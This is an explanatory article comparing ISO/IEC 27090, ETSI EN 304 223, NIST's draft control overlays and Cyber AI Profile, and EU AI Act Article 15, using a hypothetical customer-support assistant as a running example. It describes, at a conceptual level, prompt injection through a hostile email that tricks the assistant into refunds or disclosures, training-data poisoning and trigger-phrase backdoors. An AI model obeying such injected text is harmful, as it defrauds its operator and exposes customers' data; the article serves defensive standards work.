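# Security standards for AI systems: what they cover and how they compare with academic threat models

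## What an AI security standard is and what it protects

An AI security standard is a published document that tells organisations how to protect AI systems against deliberate attack. The attacker may want to change how a system behaves, copy it, read the data behind it or stop it from working. AI security is a branch of cybersecurity, and *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI (European Telecommunications Standards Institute), treats it as one. A chatbot's wrong answer is a quality problem if itKcomes from poor training by its makers, and a security problem if somebody caused it on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction and leaves out flaws that arise without an adversary.

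ETSI writes for organisations that deploy AI systems. It excludes academics who build and test systems only for research, although much of the published knowledge about attacks comes from such systems.

### Kinds of document and their force

In a requirements standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company can meet or fail. An assessor inside or outside the company can check whether it has met the requirement, a process called conformity assessment. "Should" marks guidance, which a company cannot fail. ETSI's document is a requirements standard that uses both verbs. Under it, the organisation that runs an AI system shall log what the system and its users do, and should analyse those logs, so a company that keeps the logs but never opens them has still met the requirement. A guidance standard contains only advice. One example is ISO/IEC 27090, which the International Organization for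 Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in October 2026.

Standards committees draw their members largely from industry, government and research, and they cannot make laws. A "requirement" in a standard is therefore a condition for claiming to follow it. Meeting that condition is obligatory only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

The European Commission can ask a standards body to write a standard in support of a particular EU law. If the Commission then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A company can comply in other ways, but it then has to show that they are good enough. ETSI's document is labelled a "European Standard", but that label alone does not make it a harmonised standard.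 ETSI adopted the text on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The deadline did not apply to companies. The foreword names no EU law that the text supports, and without a citation in the Official Journal, following the standard does not give a company a presumption of compliance.

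Governments also write codes of practice, which set out what a ministry or security agency expects of an industry. The UK government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Within a year, ETSI had used it as the starting point for a standard that keeps much of its content. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code."

An attack taxonomy classifies attacks and imposes no duties. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They give each attack an identifier that other documents can cite. They describe defences and their limits, but do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, and they state that the document has no force of law. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev,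 Oprea and two others, 2026), opened for comment on 9 November, with a deadline of 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, and has given those attacks a separate index.

NIST is also preparing control overlays. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a security risk, and NIST's general catalogue of controls is Special Publication 800-53. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned cases: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers. The project produced a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for the predictive case in January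 2026. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), still a preliminary draft, adds AI-specific considerations to the outcomes listed in the Cybersecurity Framework, another of the agency's general documents.

These American texts are voluntary for private companies, but procurement rules already bind many federal contractors to SP 800-53, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out. An overlay on that catalogue could become binding in the same way. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Cyber AI Profile could also become a de facto benchmark when regulators or plaintiffs ask whether a company took reasonable care, though this is a lawyers' forecast about a draft.

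### "AI" and "SI" in American documents

NIST began its overlays in 2025 under the title "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". The new title follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, so both names cover the same technologies. NIST's "SI systems" therefore include ordinary fraud classifiers, although researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human.

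Agencies don't have to change older documents, so the 2025 attack taxonomy still uses "AI" while the November 2026 draft uses "SI", though both cover the same subject and have largely the same authors. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order also called for a proposed new statutory definition within 60 days. The two terms could therefore come to mean different things if Congress or a further presidential order changes the definition.

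### What there is to protect

Security specialists traditionally describe protection under three headings. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody can change information, or how a system works, without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. NIST uses all three for its overlays. Vassilev and colleagues replace "confidentiality" with "privacy" and add misuse as a heading for generative systems, where a person gets around a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output. Misuse fits the traditional scheme badly because the victim may be a third party, and the company that runs the model may lose nothing.

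Covington's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* (2025) lists customer service and load balancing on power grids among NIST's examples of AI use that needs securing. Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant using a supplier's language model, which the company fine-tuned (trained further) on several years of past support tickets. The assistant reads incoming email, searches the company's internal documents for the relevant policy, drafts a reply and can issue refunds. A malicious email could compromise confidentiality by getting the assistant to reveal another customer's address, integrity by obtaining a refund that isn't owed, or availability by triggering so many searches that other customers have to wait.

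An asset is anything the company needs to protect. Ordinary software has assets such as source code, passwords and customer records, and the assistant has these assets too. The table lists the assets that the AI system adds, who normally has access to each one, and how an outsider might reach it.

| Asset | Who has normal access | How an outsider might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Past tickets, used as training data | Support staff, data team | Adds to them by writing to the company; may recover parts from the model's answers |
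| Supplier's base model | Supplier; the company's engineers if they hold a copy | Tampers with it before the company obtains it |
| Fine-tuned weights (the numbers that training has set) | Engineers, hosting provider | Copies them in a break-in, or imitates the model by querying it |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) | Engineers | Coaxes the assistant into repeating it |
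| Incoming email | Support staff, the assistant | Sends a message |
| Internal documents that the assistant retrieves | Employees; the assistant can read them | Gets text into a file that an employee saves, or asks the assistant about the contents |
| Tool permissions for refunds and customer records | Administrators set them; the assistant uses them | Persuades the assistant to use them |
| Logs of conversations and actions | Security and support staff | Adds to them with every message; reads them in a break-in |

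Anyone with an email account can put text into the support desk's inbox and logs, and into the training data once the company trains on recent tickets. They don't need a password, because a support desk has to accept messages from strangers.

The table also helps show who is responsible. In ETSI's terms, a Developer creates or adapts a model and a System Operator deploys it. The company here is both because it fine-tuned the model and runs it. The supplier is also a Developer. NIST's planned overlays would instead divide the assistant by task, classing it as a generative assistant when it drafts a reply and a single agent when it pays a refund.

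### Why patches and access control leave a gap

A vulnerability in ordinary software is usually a mistake at an identifiable place in the code. The vendor can patch it and test whether the fault is gone. The assistant's behaviour, by contrast, comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusted to fit examples. If it grants refunds too readily whenever a message contains a certain phrase, there is no line of code to correct. The company can retrain the model or add a filter in front of it, but it cannot test every wording that might trigger the fault again, and retraining may change the model's other behaviour.

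ETSI requires developers to provide patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot. It also expects that developers will find poisoned training data only after training, if at all. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that the agency believes supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems.

Access control has a different weakness. It protects the file that holds the weights well enough, as it does any valuable file. But when the assistant requests a refund, the refund system checks only whether the assistant is allowed to issue refunds, which it is. That check can't detect that a sentence in a stranger's email prompted the request.

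The sentence can have that effect because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, containing the system prompt, perhaps a retrieved document, and the customer's message. The model generates a continuation of the whole sequence. Database designers solved a similar problem by letting programmers send a command separately from the values it works on, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent barrier. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but this is a learned behaviour and can fail on an input that nobody tried.

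Detection is also harder for AI systems. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the concern that monitoring networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that holds credentials for several services. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce what happened, because a model can answer differently under similar conditions. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measured failure rates, but NIST took them seriously enough to plan a revision of its incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

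Conventional security still provides much of the protection. Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. For example, if the payment system enforces a refund limit, the support assistant can't exceed it, whatever input the model receives.

### Attack families and the life cycle

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most attacks occur mainly in one or two of these stages.

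At the design stage there is no model to attack yet, but the company's choices determine how much damage a later attack can do. For example, the company decides whether the assistant can issue any refund on its own or only small ones.

**Poisoning** happens mainly during development. The attacker tampers with training data, or with a model or component used in training, to change how the resulting model behaves. A fraudster might send the support desk dozens of plausible tickets in the hope that the company will train on them. ETSI's definition covers only malicious data in training sets, while Vassilev and colleagues also list model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself. Model poisoning matters more as companies build on models made by others, and SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* links the taxonomy's separate treatment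 of it to the wide use of third-party models. A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The assistant might handle every test correctly and still approve any refund request that contains a particular odd phrase.

Once the company deploys the assistant, attackers can target it through its inputs and outputs. **Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, as when a spammer misspells words to get past the filter in front of the assistant. **Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the model reads it in other material, such as a web page, a document or an email. Vassilev and colleagues index evasion only under predictive systems and prompt injection only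 under generative ones, but the support desk faces both because it uses a filter and a language model.

Other attacks on a deployed system steal the model, expose its training data or reduce its availability. **Model theft** is obtaining a model or its abilities without permission, either by copying the weights or by querying the model many times and training a copy on the answers. NIST calls the query method model extraction. In **membership inference**, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. For the support assistant, that could reveal that a named person once complained about a medical product. In **model inversion**, the attacker goes further and infers sensitive content of the training data from the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use the term energy-latency attacks for attacks on availability in which the input makes the model use far more computing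 time than usual.

All of these continue during maintenance, and poisoning becomes possible again each time the company retrains on new tickets. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, because the earlier tests were run on a model the company no longer uses.

Retiring the system leaves behind a copy of the weights in cloud storage, the ticket archive, and perhaps a refund credential that nobody revoked. Someone who finds the old weights can query them without limit to test whether particular records were in the training data. ETSI requires the company to involve whoever controls the data and to securely delete the data and configuration details.

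## What ISO, ETSI and NIST ask organisations to do

As of early December 2026, organisations can follow two finished texts on securing AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on each type of attack, and ETSI's EN 304 223 assigns duties for each phase of a system's life. NIST's control overlays and Cyber AI Profile are still outlines or drafts. Unlike ISO and ETSI, NIST is adding notes on AI to security catalogues that many organisations already use.

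### ISO/IEC 27090

A working group of the joint ISO and IEC technical committee began the standard in 2022. The German standards body took comments on a full draft until 9 July 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), and ISO published the final text on 14 October 2026. ISO sells its standards, and the last draft of this one cost at least €233.60 in Germany, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). The scope statement is free, and a commentary site, ISO27001security, has a free outline of the contents on its page *ISO/IEC 27090*. Anyone who has not bought the standard depends on that outline for its clauses, the attacks it lists and what it omits.

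ISO/IEC 27090 is for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI systems, according to the scope statement reproduced in ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry. It is meant to help them understand what AI-specific threats could do to them, and how to detect and mitigate those threats. The 2025 draft, as quoted in ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025), covered "security threats and failures", whereas the final text covers "threats and compromises". A system can fail without an attacker, so the new wording probably narrows the standard to deliberate attack.

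Most of the substance is in clauses 5 to 7. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI systems, clause 6 covers the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. These interactions can involve trade-offs. For example, if the support desk keeps full conversation logs, investigators have more to work with after an attack, but a thief who breaks in has more customer data to take. Annex A maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

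According to ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and output injection. (In output injection, a model's answer carries an attack into the next system that processes it, such as a web page that displays a drafted reply.) Each threat gets about a page, which describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. That is enough space to explain why a hospital should care about membership inference, for example, but it leaves little room for a test procedure. Readers who need one have to follow the standard's long list of references, which includes academic research.

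Some of the material in ISO/IEC 27090 came from OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free and open guide to AI threats and controls by a non-profit software security community. The *AI Exchange* puts its contribution at 70 pages, though the committee may not have kept them all.

The commentator at ISO27001security criticises several omissions in the standard. It contains little on accidents such as bugs, design flaws and power failures, or on attacks by insiders. It covers only threats to the owner of an AI system, so it does not address a spammer who uses a chatbot to learn new tricks. It also excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems and the use of AI for defence.

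Leaving out accidents fits the usual definition of security. The gap on insiders is harder to explain, because an engineer with access to the fine-tuned weights can copy them without any special technique. A company would have to cover that risk through its general security programme, and ISO's abstract describes established cybersecurity practices as essential. Excluding AI attackers may make little difference for prompt injection, since the support assistant receives the same text whether a person or another company's agent wrote it.

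The commentator also questions the emphasis on detection, which could suggest that controls work only after someone notices an attack. Some controls, such as a refund limit in the payment system, work even if nobody does.

### How the ETSI standard came about

EN 304 223 has a longer public history, beginning in 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidelines for secure AI system development. The UK government based its voluntary code on similar material and consulted on it internationally in 2024, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK. ETSI turned this material into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards organisations considered a revised version between 8 September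 and 8 December 2025 and approved it as a European Standard.

The UK government also plans to update its code to match the standard that grew out of it. The guidelines, the code, the specification and the standard are four stages of the same line of thought, so a principle that appears in all four does not have four independent endorsements. ISO/IEC 27090 is not fully independent of this line either. ETSI refers readers to the OWASP AI Exchange under 10 of its 13 principles.

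The standard has several companion documents. TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples and more detail on the life cycle and on open-source models. TS 104 216, on checking conformity, was still in development when techUK wrote. ETSI lists all of these as "informative" references, so a company can conform without following them. For example, an assessor cannot fail a company for meeting a requirement in a different way from the guide's examples. A further report, TR 104 159, will apply the principles to generative AI. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), it will cover deepfakes, disinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality, so its scope will extend beyond attacks on the system itself.

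IDM reports that Australia based its mandatory security rules for internet-connected consumer devices, in force from March 2026, on an earlier voluntary ETSI standard, EN 303 645. No government is reported to have done the same with EN 304 223.

### Roles and principles

Besides Developers and System Operators, ETSI gives duties to Data Custodians, who control permissions for the data a system uses and are responsible for the integrity of that data. The other two groups are End-users, who are employees and consumers using the system, and Affected Entities, which are people and technologies that the system may affect even though they don't use it. These two groups mainly receive information and help, but End-users have one duty, to protect sensitive data such as training data against unauthorised access.

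ETSI's standard excludes academic researchers only until they deploy a system. A university laboratory that attacks its own test model has no duties under the standard, but the university would become a System Operator if it put that model behind a public enquiry service.

The standard's wording is imprecise in places, so a company using it has to decide for itself how to interpret those parts. The definition of Affected Entities covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems, which is odd given the name. The principle on supply chains lists Data Custodians among those mainly responsible, but none of its six provisions mentions them.

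The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions. The table sorts them by the verb that carries the duty.

| Phase | Principle | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 | 0 |
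| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
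| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **45** | **23** | **4** |

The principles on assets, infrastructure and supply chains, where AI security most resembles ordinary IT security, contain mostly requirements, while those on human oversight, testing and monitoring contain mostly advice. One likely reason is that committees agree on duties more easily when practice is already established, and there is not yet an agreed way to test a language model against every hostile input.

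ETSI often combines requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") on the same subject. It requires Developers to assess the security of whatever they release and System Operators to test before deployment, but only recommends that the testers be independent and that they check whether the model's outputs reveal its training data. Similarly, Developers and System Operators "shall analyse" threats, but threat modelling "should" address poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A company could therefore leave membership inference out of its analysis and still meet the requirement.

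ETSI's coverage of prompt injection is even weaker. The introduction names it as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but no provision mentions it by name. The standard still covers it through a general duty to design and build systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It defines an adversarial attack to include any specially crafted input that causes errors or unintended outcomes, which could include a hostile email.

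Unlike most of the others, that general duty to withstand attacks requires a result rather than a specific act. A company can prove that it has published a vulnerability disclosure policy by showing an assessor the page. To demonstrate that its system withstands attacks, it would have to choose which attacks to try, how hard to try them and how many successes to tolerate, and ETSI gives no figure for any of these. ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk whatever controls an organisation applies, so "withstand" can hardly mean that no attack ever succeeds. By contrast, a separate European draft, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough.

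Other provisions more openly let the company decide how much protection to provide. System Operators shall apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on considerations that include cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Where training data or model weights could be confidential, Developers shall protect them in a "proportionate" way. Two firms with the same assistant could therefore choose different levels of protection and both conform. This flexibility lets a small retailer and a bank use one document, but it also means that a customer can infer little from a claim of conformity about how well a system is protected.

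### The support assistant under the ETSI standard

The company with the support assistant is both Developer and System Operator. Its Data Custodian would probably be the team that controls the ticket archive and customer records. The standard requires this team to take part in deciding what data the assistant needs and to make sure that the assistant's use suits the sensitivity of that data.

Before building anything, the company has to write down the business problem, the security risks that an AI solution would bring and its plans for dealing with them. It then has to do a risk assessment and due diligence on the supplier's base model, and rerun evaluations instead of relying on the supplier's results. The company can use a poorly documented model, but it must justify the choice in writing, put mitigating controls in place and share the justification with End-users. The supplier has to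 release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, so that the company can confirm that nobody altered the model in transit. This check cannot detect tampering that happened before the supplier computed the hashes.

The past tickets are a harder case because ETSI requires Developers to document the source of training data only if it came from public sources, where attackers might have poisoned it. The ticket archive is private, so the requirement does not cover it, even though outsiders can poison it much as they can a web page. The company still has to keep an audit trail for its datasets. It also has to check and clean its data, and do so again when it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI advises recording the source of fine-tuning data but does not require it.

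The tickets also raise a practical difficulty, because training data that isn't based on public material is allowed only in the training and development environments, and support staff need the same tickets in their live help-desk software. The sensible reading seems to be that the company can treat the training set as a separate copy and restrict only that copy, although the provision doesn't say so explicitly.

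The most useful provision against a hostile email that asks for a refund concerns permissions. The company must limit an AI system's permissions in other systems to what its function requires, and must assess the risk of those permissions. This removes the assistant's access to payroll or to bulk exports of customer records. It doesn't determine how large a refund the assistant can issue, because the company itself defines the function. A company that defines the job as refunding any purchase in full can argue that unlimited refunds are necessary, while one that defines it as settling small claims has to set a low limit. The provision obliges the company to make this choice consciously.

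The company may prefer to have an employee approve each refund. Building in human oversight is only recommended, but if the company counts approval as a control against risk, it must design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. A bare "approve" button on a busy screen would be weak evidence of such measures. Showing the customer's original email and purchase record next to the proposed refund would be stronger evidence.

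The supplier and the company will be unable to remove some risks, probably including prompt injection. ETSI requires Developers to tell System Operators about unresolved threats, and System Operators to tell End-users. The notice should describe the risks and their possible effects in detail. This is sensible for support staff, who can learn to check unusual requests more carefully. But End-users also include consumers, and a detailed notice to every customer would reach fraudsters too. The company would probably need to give customers a more general version.

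The table sets out what the company would have to produce, with the number of the provision behind each item.

| Kind | What the company produces | Force | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Statement of the business problem, AI security risks and mitigations | Requirement | 5.1.2-1 |
| | AI security training, adapted to each job | Requirement | 5.1.1-1, 5.1.1-1.1 |
| | Risk assessment and due diligence for the supplier's model | Requirement | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7 |
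| | Threat analysis, revisited whenever a setting changes | Requirement | 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1 |
| | Inventory of assets and their connections | Requirement | 5.2.1-1 |
| | Audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Requirement | 5.1.2-3 |
| | Sources of fine-tuning data, limitations and failure modes | Advice | 5.2.4-1.1 |
| | Log of changes to the system prompt | Advice | 5.2.4-3 |
| | Published vulnerability disclosure policy | Requirement | 5.2.2-4 |
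| | Incident management plan and recovery plan | Requirement | 5.2.2-5 |
| | Notices on data use, the assistant's limits and coming model updates | Requirement | 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.2.3-4 |
| | Logs of system and user actions | Requirement | 5.4.2-1 |
| Tests | New evaluation of the supplier's model | Requirement | 5.2.3-3 |
| | Security assessment before release and testing before deployment | Requirement | 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2 |
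| | Trial of the incident and recovery plans | Requirement | 5.2.2-5 |
| | Use of independent security testers | Advice | 5.2.5-2.1 |
| | Check whether replies expose training data or give users undue influence | Advice | 5.2.5-4, 5.2.5-4.1 |
| | New round of security tests after a major update | Advice | 5.4.1-2 |
| Decisions | Permissions in the refund and customer systems | Requirement | 5.1.2-6 |
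| | Controls to apply, given cost and risk tolerance | Requirement | 5.1.3-1.3 |
| | Treatment of functions the desk doesn't need, such as image input | Requirement | 5.1.3-1.2 |
| | Role of a human in approving actions | Advice | 5.1.4-1 |
| | Deletion of data and configuration at retirement | Requirement | 5.5.1-2 |

Most of the required items are documents and plans, which a company can prepare with skills it already has, but the tests require people who know how to attack a language model. ETSI specifies no set of hostile emails and no pass mark, so a company could claim to have tested whether it tried ten obvious injections before launch or hired specialists for a month.

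### NIST's control overlays

NIST's overlays start from the controls that an organisation already has. SP 800-53B, a companion to the SP 800-53 catalogue, sorts the controls into baselines for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay developers can select controls, change their wording, add guidance on applying them, and fill in parameters. A parameter is a blank in a control, such as how often an organisation has to scan for vulnerabilities.

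The predictive use case, one of five planned, is for organisations that use models to classify, recommend or forecast, for instance when reviewing job applications or deciding on credit. NIST plans to link the catalogue's use case for developers to two of its existing documents, one on secure development and one on the misuse of powerful models.

Only the predictive case has detailed content. In the annotated outline of January 2026, NIST (2026) works through two business uses. In one, a model analyses sensor data to predict when machinery will fail and then orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' résumés, and the employer updates it after seeing which hires succeed. The outline covers each use both with the model on the organisation's own computers and with an outside provider.

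The recruitment case closely resembles the support desk. In both, strangers send in documents, a model processes them, and the organisation later trains on the results. An applicant could try to influence the next version of the model just as a customer could by writing misleading tickets. The outline could also apply directly to the spam filter in front of the assistant, because the filter is a predictive system.

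The outline gives eleven sample controls in a fixed format. Each entry contains:

- whether the control is already in the moderate baseline
- the life-cycle stages in which it applies
- any assumptions about the organisation
- the AI-specific tailoring
- the identifiers of relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy

The control on least privilege, which limits every user and program to the access it needs, is a typical entry. NIST extends it to "non-human identities", including services and AI agents. An organisation would consider giving its training pipeline, live model and monitoring tools separate accounts, each restricted to particular datasets and model files. An attacker who took over the monitoring account could then not use it to alter the training data. The entry cites the taxonomy's identifiers for model poisoning and data poisoning.

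Under another entry, on unauthorised commands, software that takes in data should be able to recognise system-level commands hidden in it, much as existing tools recognise SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. The comparison suits a predictive system, because such commands have a known syntax that a filter can search for, but it would fit the assistant poorly, since an attacker's instruction there can be an ordinary English sentence.

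Five of the eleven sample controls are already in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that follows the baseline has them in some form. The predictive overlay adds the other six, which include preventing exfiltration and testing against quality metrics before deployment. It adds explanatory discussion to all eleven but does not change the wording of any control. For one control it also fills in a parameter, setting vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. On this evidence, the overlay will mainly help security staff interpret controls they already know, though NIST calls the list incomplete and proposes nearly 50 further controls for consideration. These range from penetration testing and records of where components came from to automatic voltage controls.

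The approach assumes that the organisation has a working cybersecurity programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. Many federal agencies and contractors would meet these conditions. A small firm that runs a support assistant on a cloud service might not, and the overlay would then refer to controls it does not have. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

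NIST has delayed the overlays. When it planned the series, it aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved this to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026, and planned the final versions for 2027 if resources allow. NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026 to change the name, but the page lists no draft later than the January outline. There is still no overlay text to apply to the support assistant's language model or its power to issue refunds.

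### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is more general than the overlays, describing outcomes instead of controls. It arranges these outcomes under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, and the draft gives considerations for each subcategory in three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI.

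The scope is therefore wider than that of the ISO and ETSI standards. A company with no AI systems of its own can use the "Thwart" material, because criminals may use AI against its ordinary systems. Much of the Profile would not help the support desk protect its assistant. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether they would prefer the three areas as separate documents.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting in April, focuses on two problems with it. The first was the priority level, from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational"), that the draft gave every subcategory to help organisations decide what to do first. Reviewers found the levels unclear, and some asked why a subcategory could have different levels in different areas. NIST considered refining the levels, adding a fourth, or replacing them with a scale of how far AI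 changes each task, but it preferred to remove priorities altogether.

There are good reasons for removing the priorities. A hospital and a shop face different risks, and priorities set in 2026 could soon look out of date. An organisation might also struggle to get funding for a measure it considers vital if NIST had given it the lowest priority. But priorities are most useful to organisations that lack the expertise to set their own. Without them, a small security team has to rank a long list of considerations on its own.

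The second problem was the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft used wherever it identified nothing specific to AI. NIST gives the example of encryption, which protects stored model weights in the same way as other stored data. Some reviewers objected that the phrase has no fixed meaning because practices differ between organisations. Others argued that standard controls can't fully handle prompt attacks, theft of model weights and risks in training data, and that the phrase could hide this.

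NIST proposed to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified" instead, and it had to choose between definitions of that phrase. One would have reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, to the connections between systems, and to the channels through which a model produces output and takes actions. NIST preferred a shorter definition, that the existing security programme is "sufficient for AI systems" on that point. The longer definition would have been more useful to the company with the support assistant, because the company may have good access controls in general and still not have thought of applying them to the link between the assistant and the refund system.

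Executive Gov reported that NIST planned to publish the next version, an initial public draft, in 2026. Further sessions in May covered agents, "zero trust" (checking every request instead of trusting anything inside the network), and formats for different readers. By mid-November the agency had renamed the project, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 draft therefore remains the latest full text, although NIST has said it would like to change two of its main features.

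### Which document covers which attack

The table compares the two finished standards with NIST's outline for predictive AI. "General requirement" means that a provision is broad enough to include the attack but does not name it. The ISO column relies on ISO27001security's public outline, which names only some of the dozen or more threats. The Cyber AI Profile has no column because it is organised by security outcome, not by attack. NIST's attack taxonomy has no column because it contains no requirements.

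| Attack | ISO/IEC 27090 | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST outline, predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Advice | Requirement to check data and to document public sources | Draft advice |
| Model poisoning | Advice | General requirement to assess outside components and evaluate released models | Draft advice |
| Backdoors | Not in the public outline | General requirement, through the same provisions | Not named |
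| Evasion | Advice | General requirement to withstand adversarial attacks | Draft advice |
| Prompt injection | Advice | General requirement; named only in the introduction | Not covered; overlays for generative and agent systems still to come |
| Model theft | Advice | Requirement to protect confidential weights and to control access through external interfaces | Draft advice |
| Membership inference and model inversion | Advice | Advice to include them in threat modelling and to check outputs | Draft advice |
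| Attacks on availability | Not in the public outline | General requirement to withstand unexpected inputs | Draft advice on denial of service |
| Misuse that harms third parties | Not covered | Advice to tell users which uses are prohibited | Not named |

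## Reviews of the standards: coverage, testable requirements and pace

A security standard for AI has to settle what to protect, which threats to protect it from, and how much protection is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks work on such standards seventh for cost-effectiveness, sets out these three questions. ISO and ETSI standards cover the first two in detail and largely leave the third to the organisation applying the standard. In the EU, the amount of protection has legal consequences, because the AI Act requires companies to give the "high-risk" systems they supply an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

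### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is built into a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit decisions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but customer-service agents only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. Article 15 would therefore not normally apply to the support assistant, but it would apply to a résumé screener like the one in NIST's predictive outline.

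Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity in three steps:

- The system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
- The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.
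- For weaknesses specific to AI, the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The word "appropriate" appears in the general duty and in both steps on solutions. Prompt injection isn't on the list, although a provider could reasonably count it as an input designed to make the model make a mistake.

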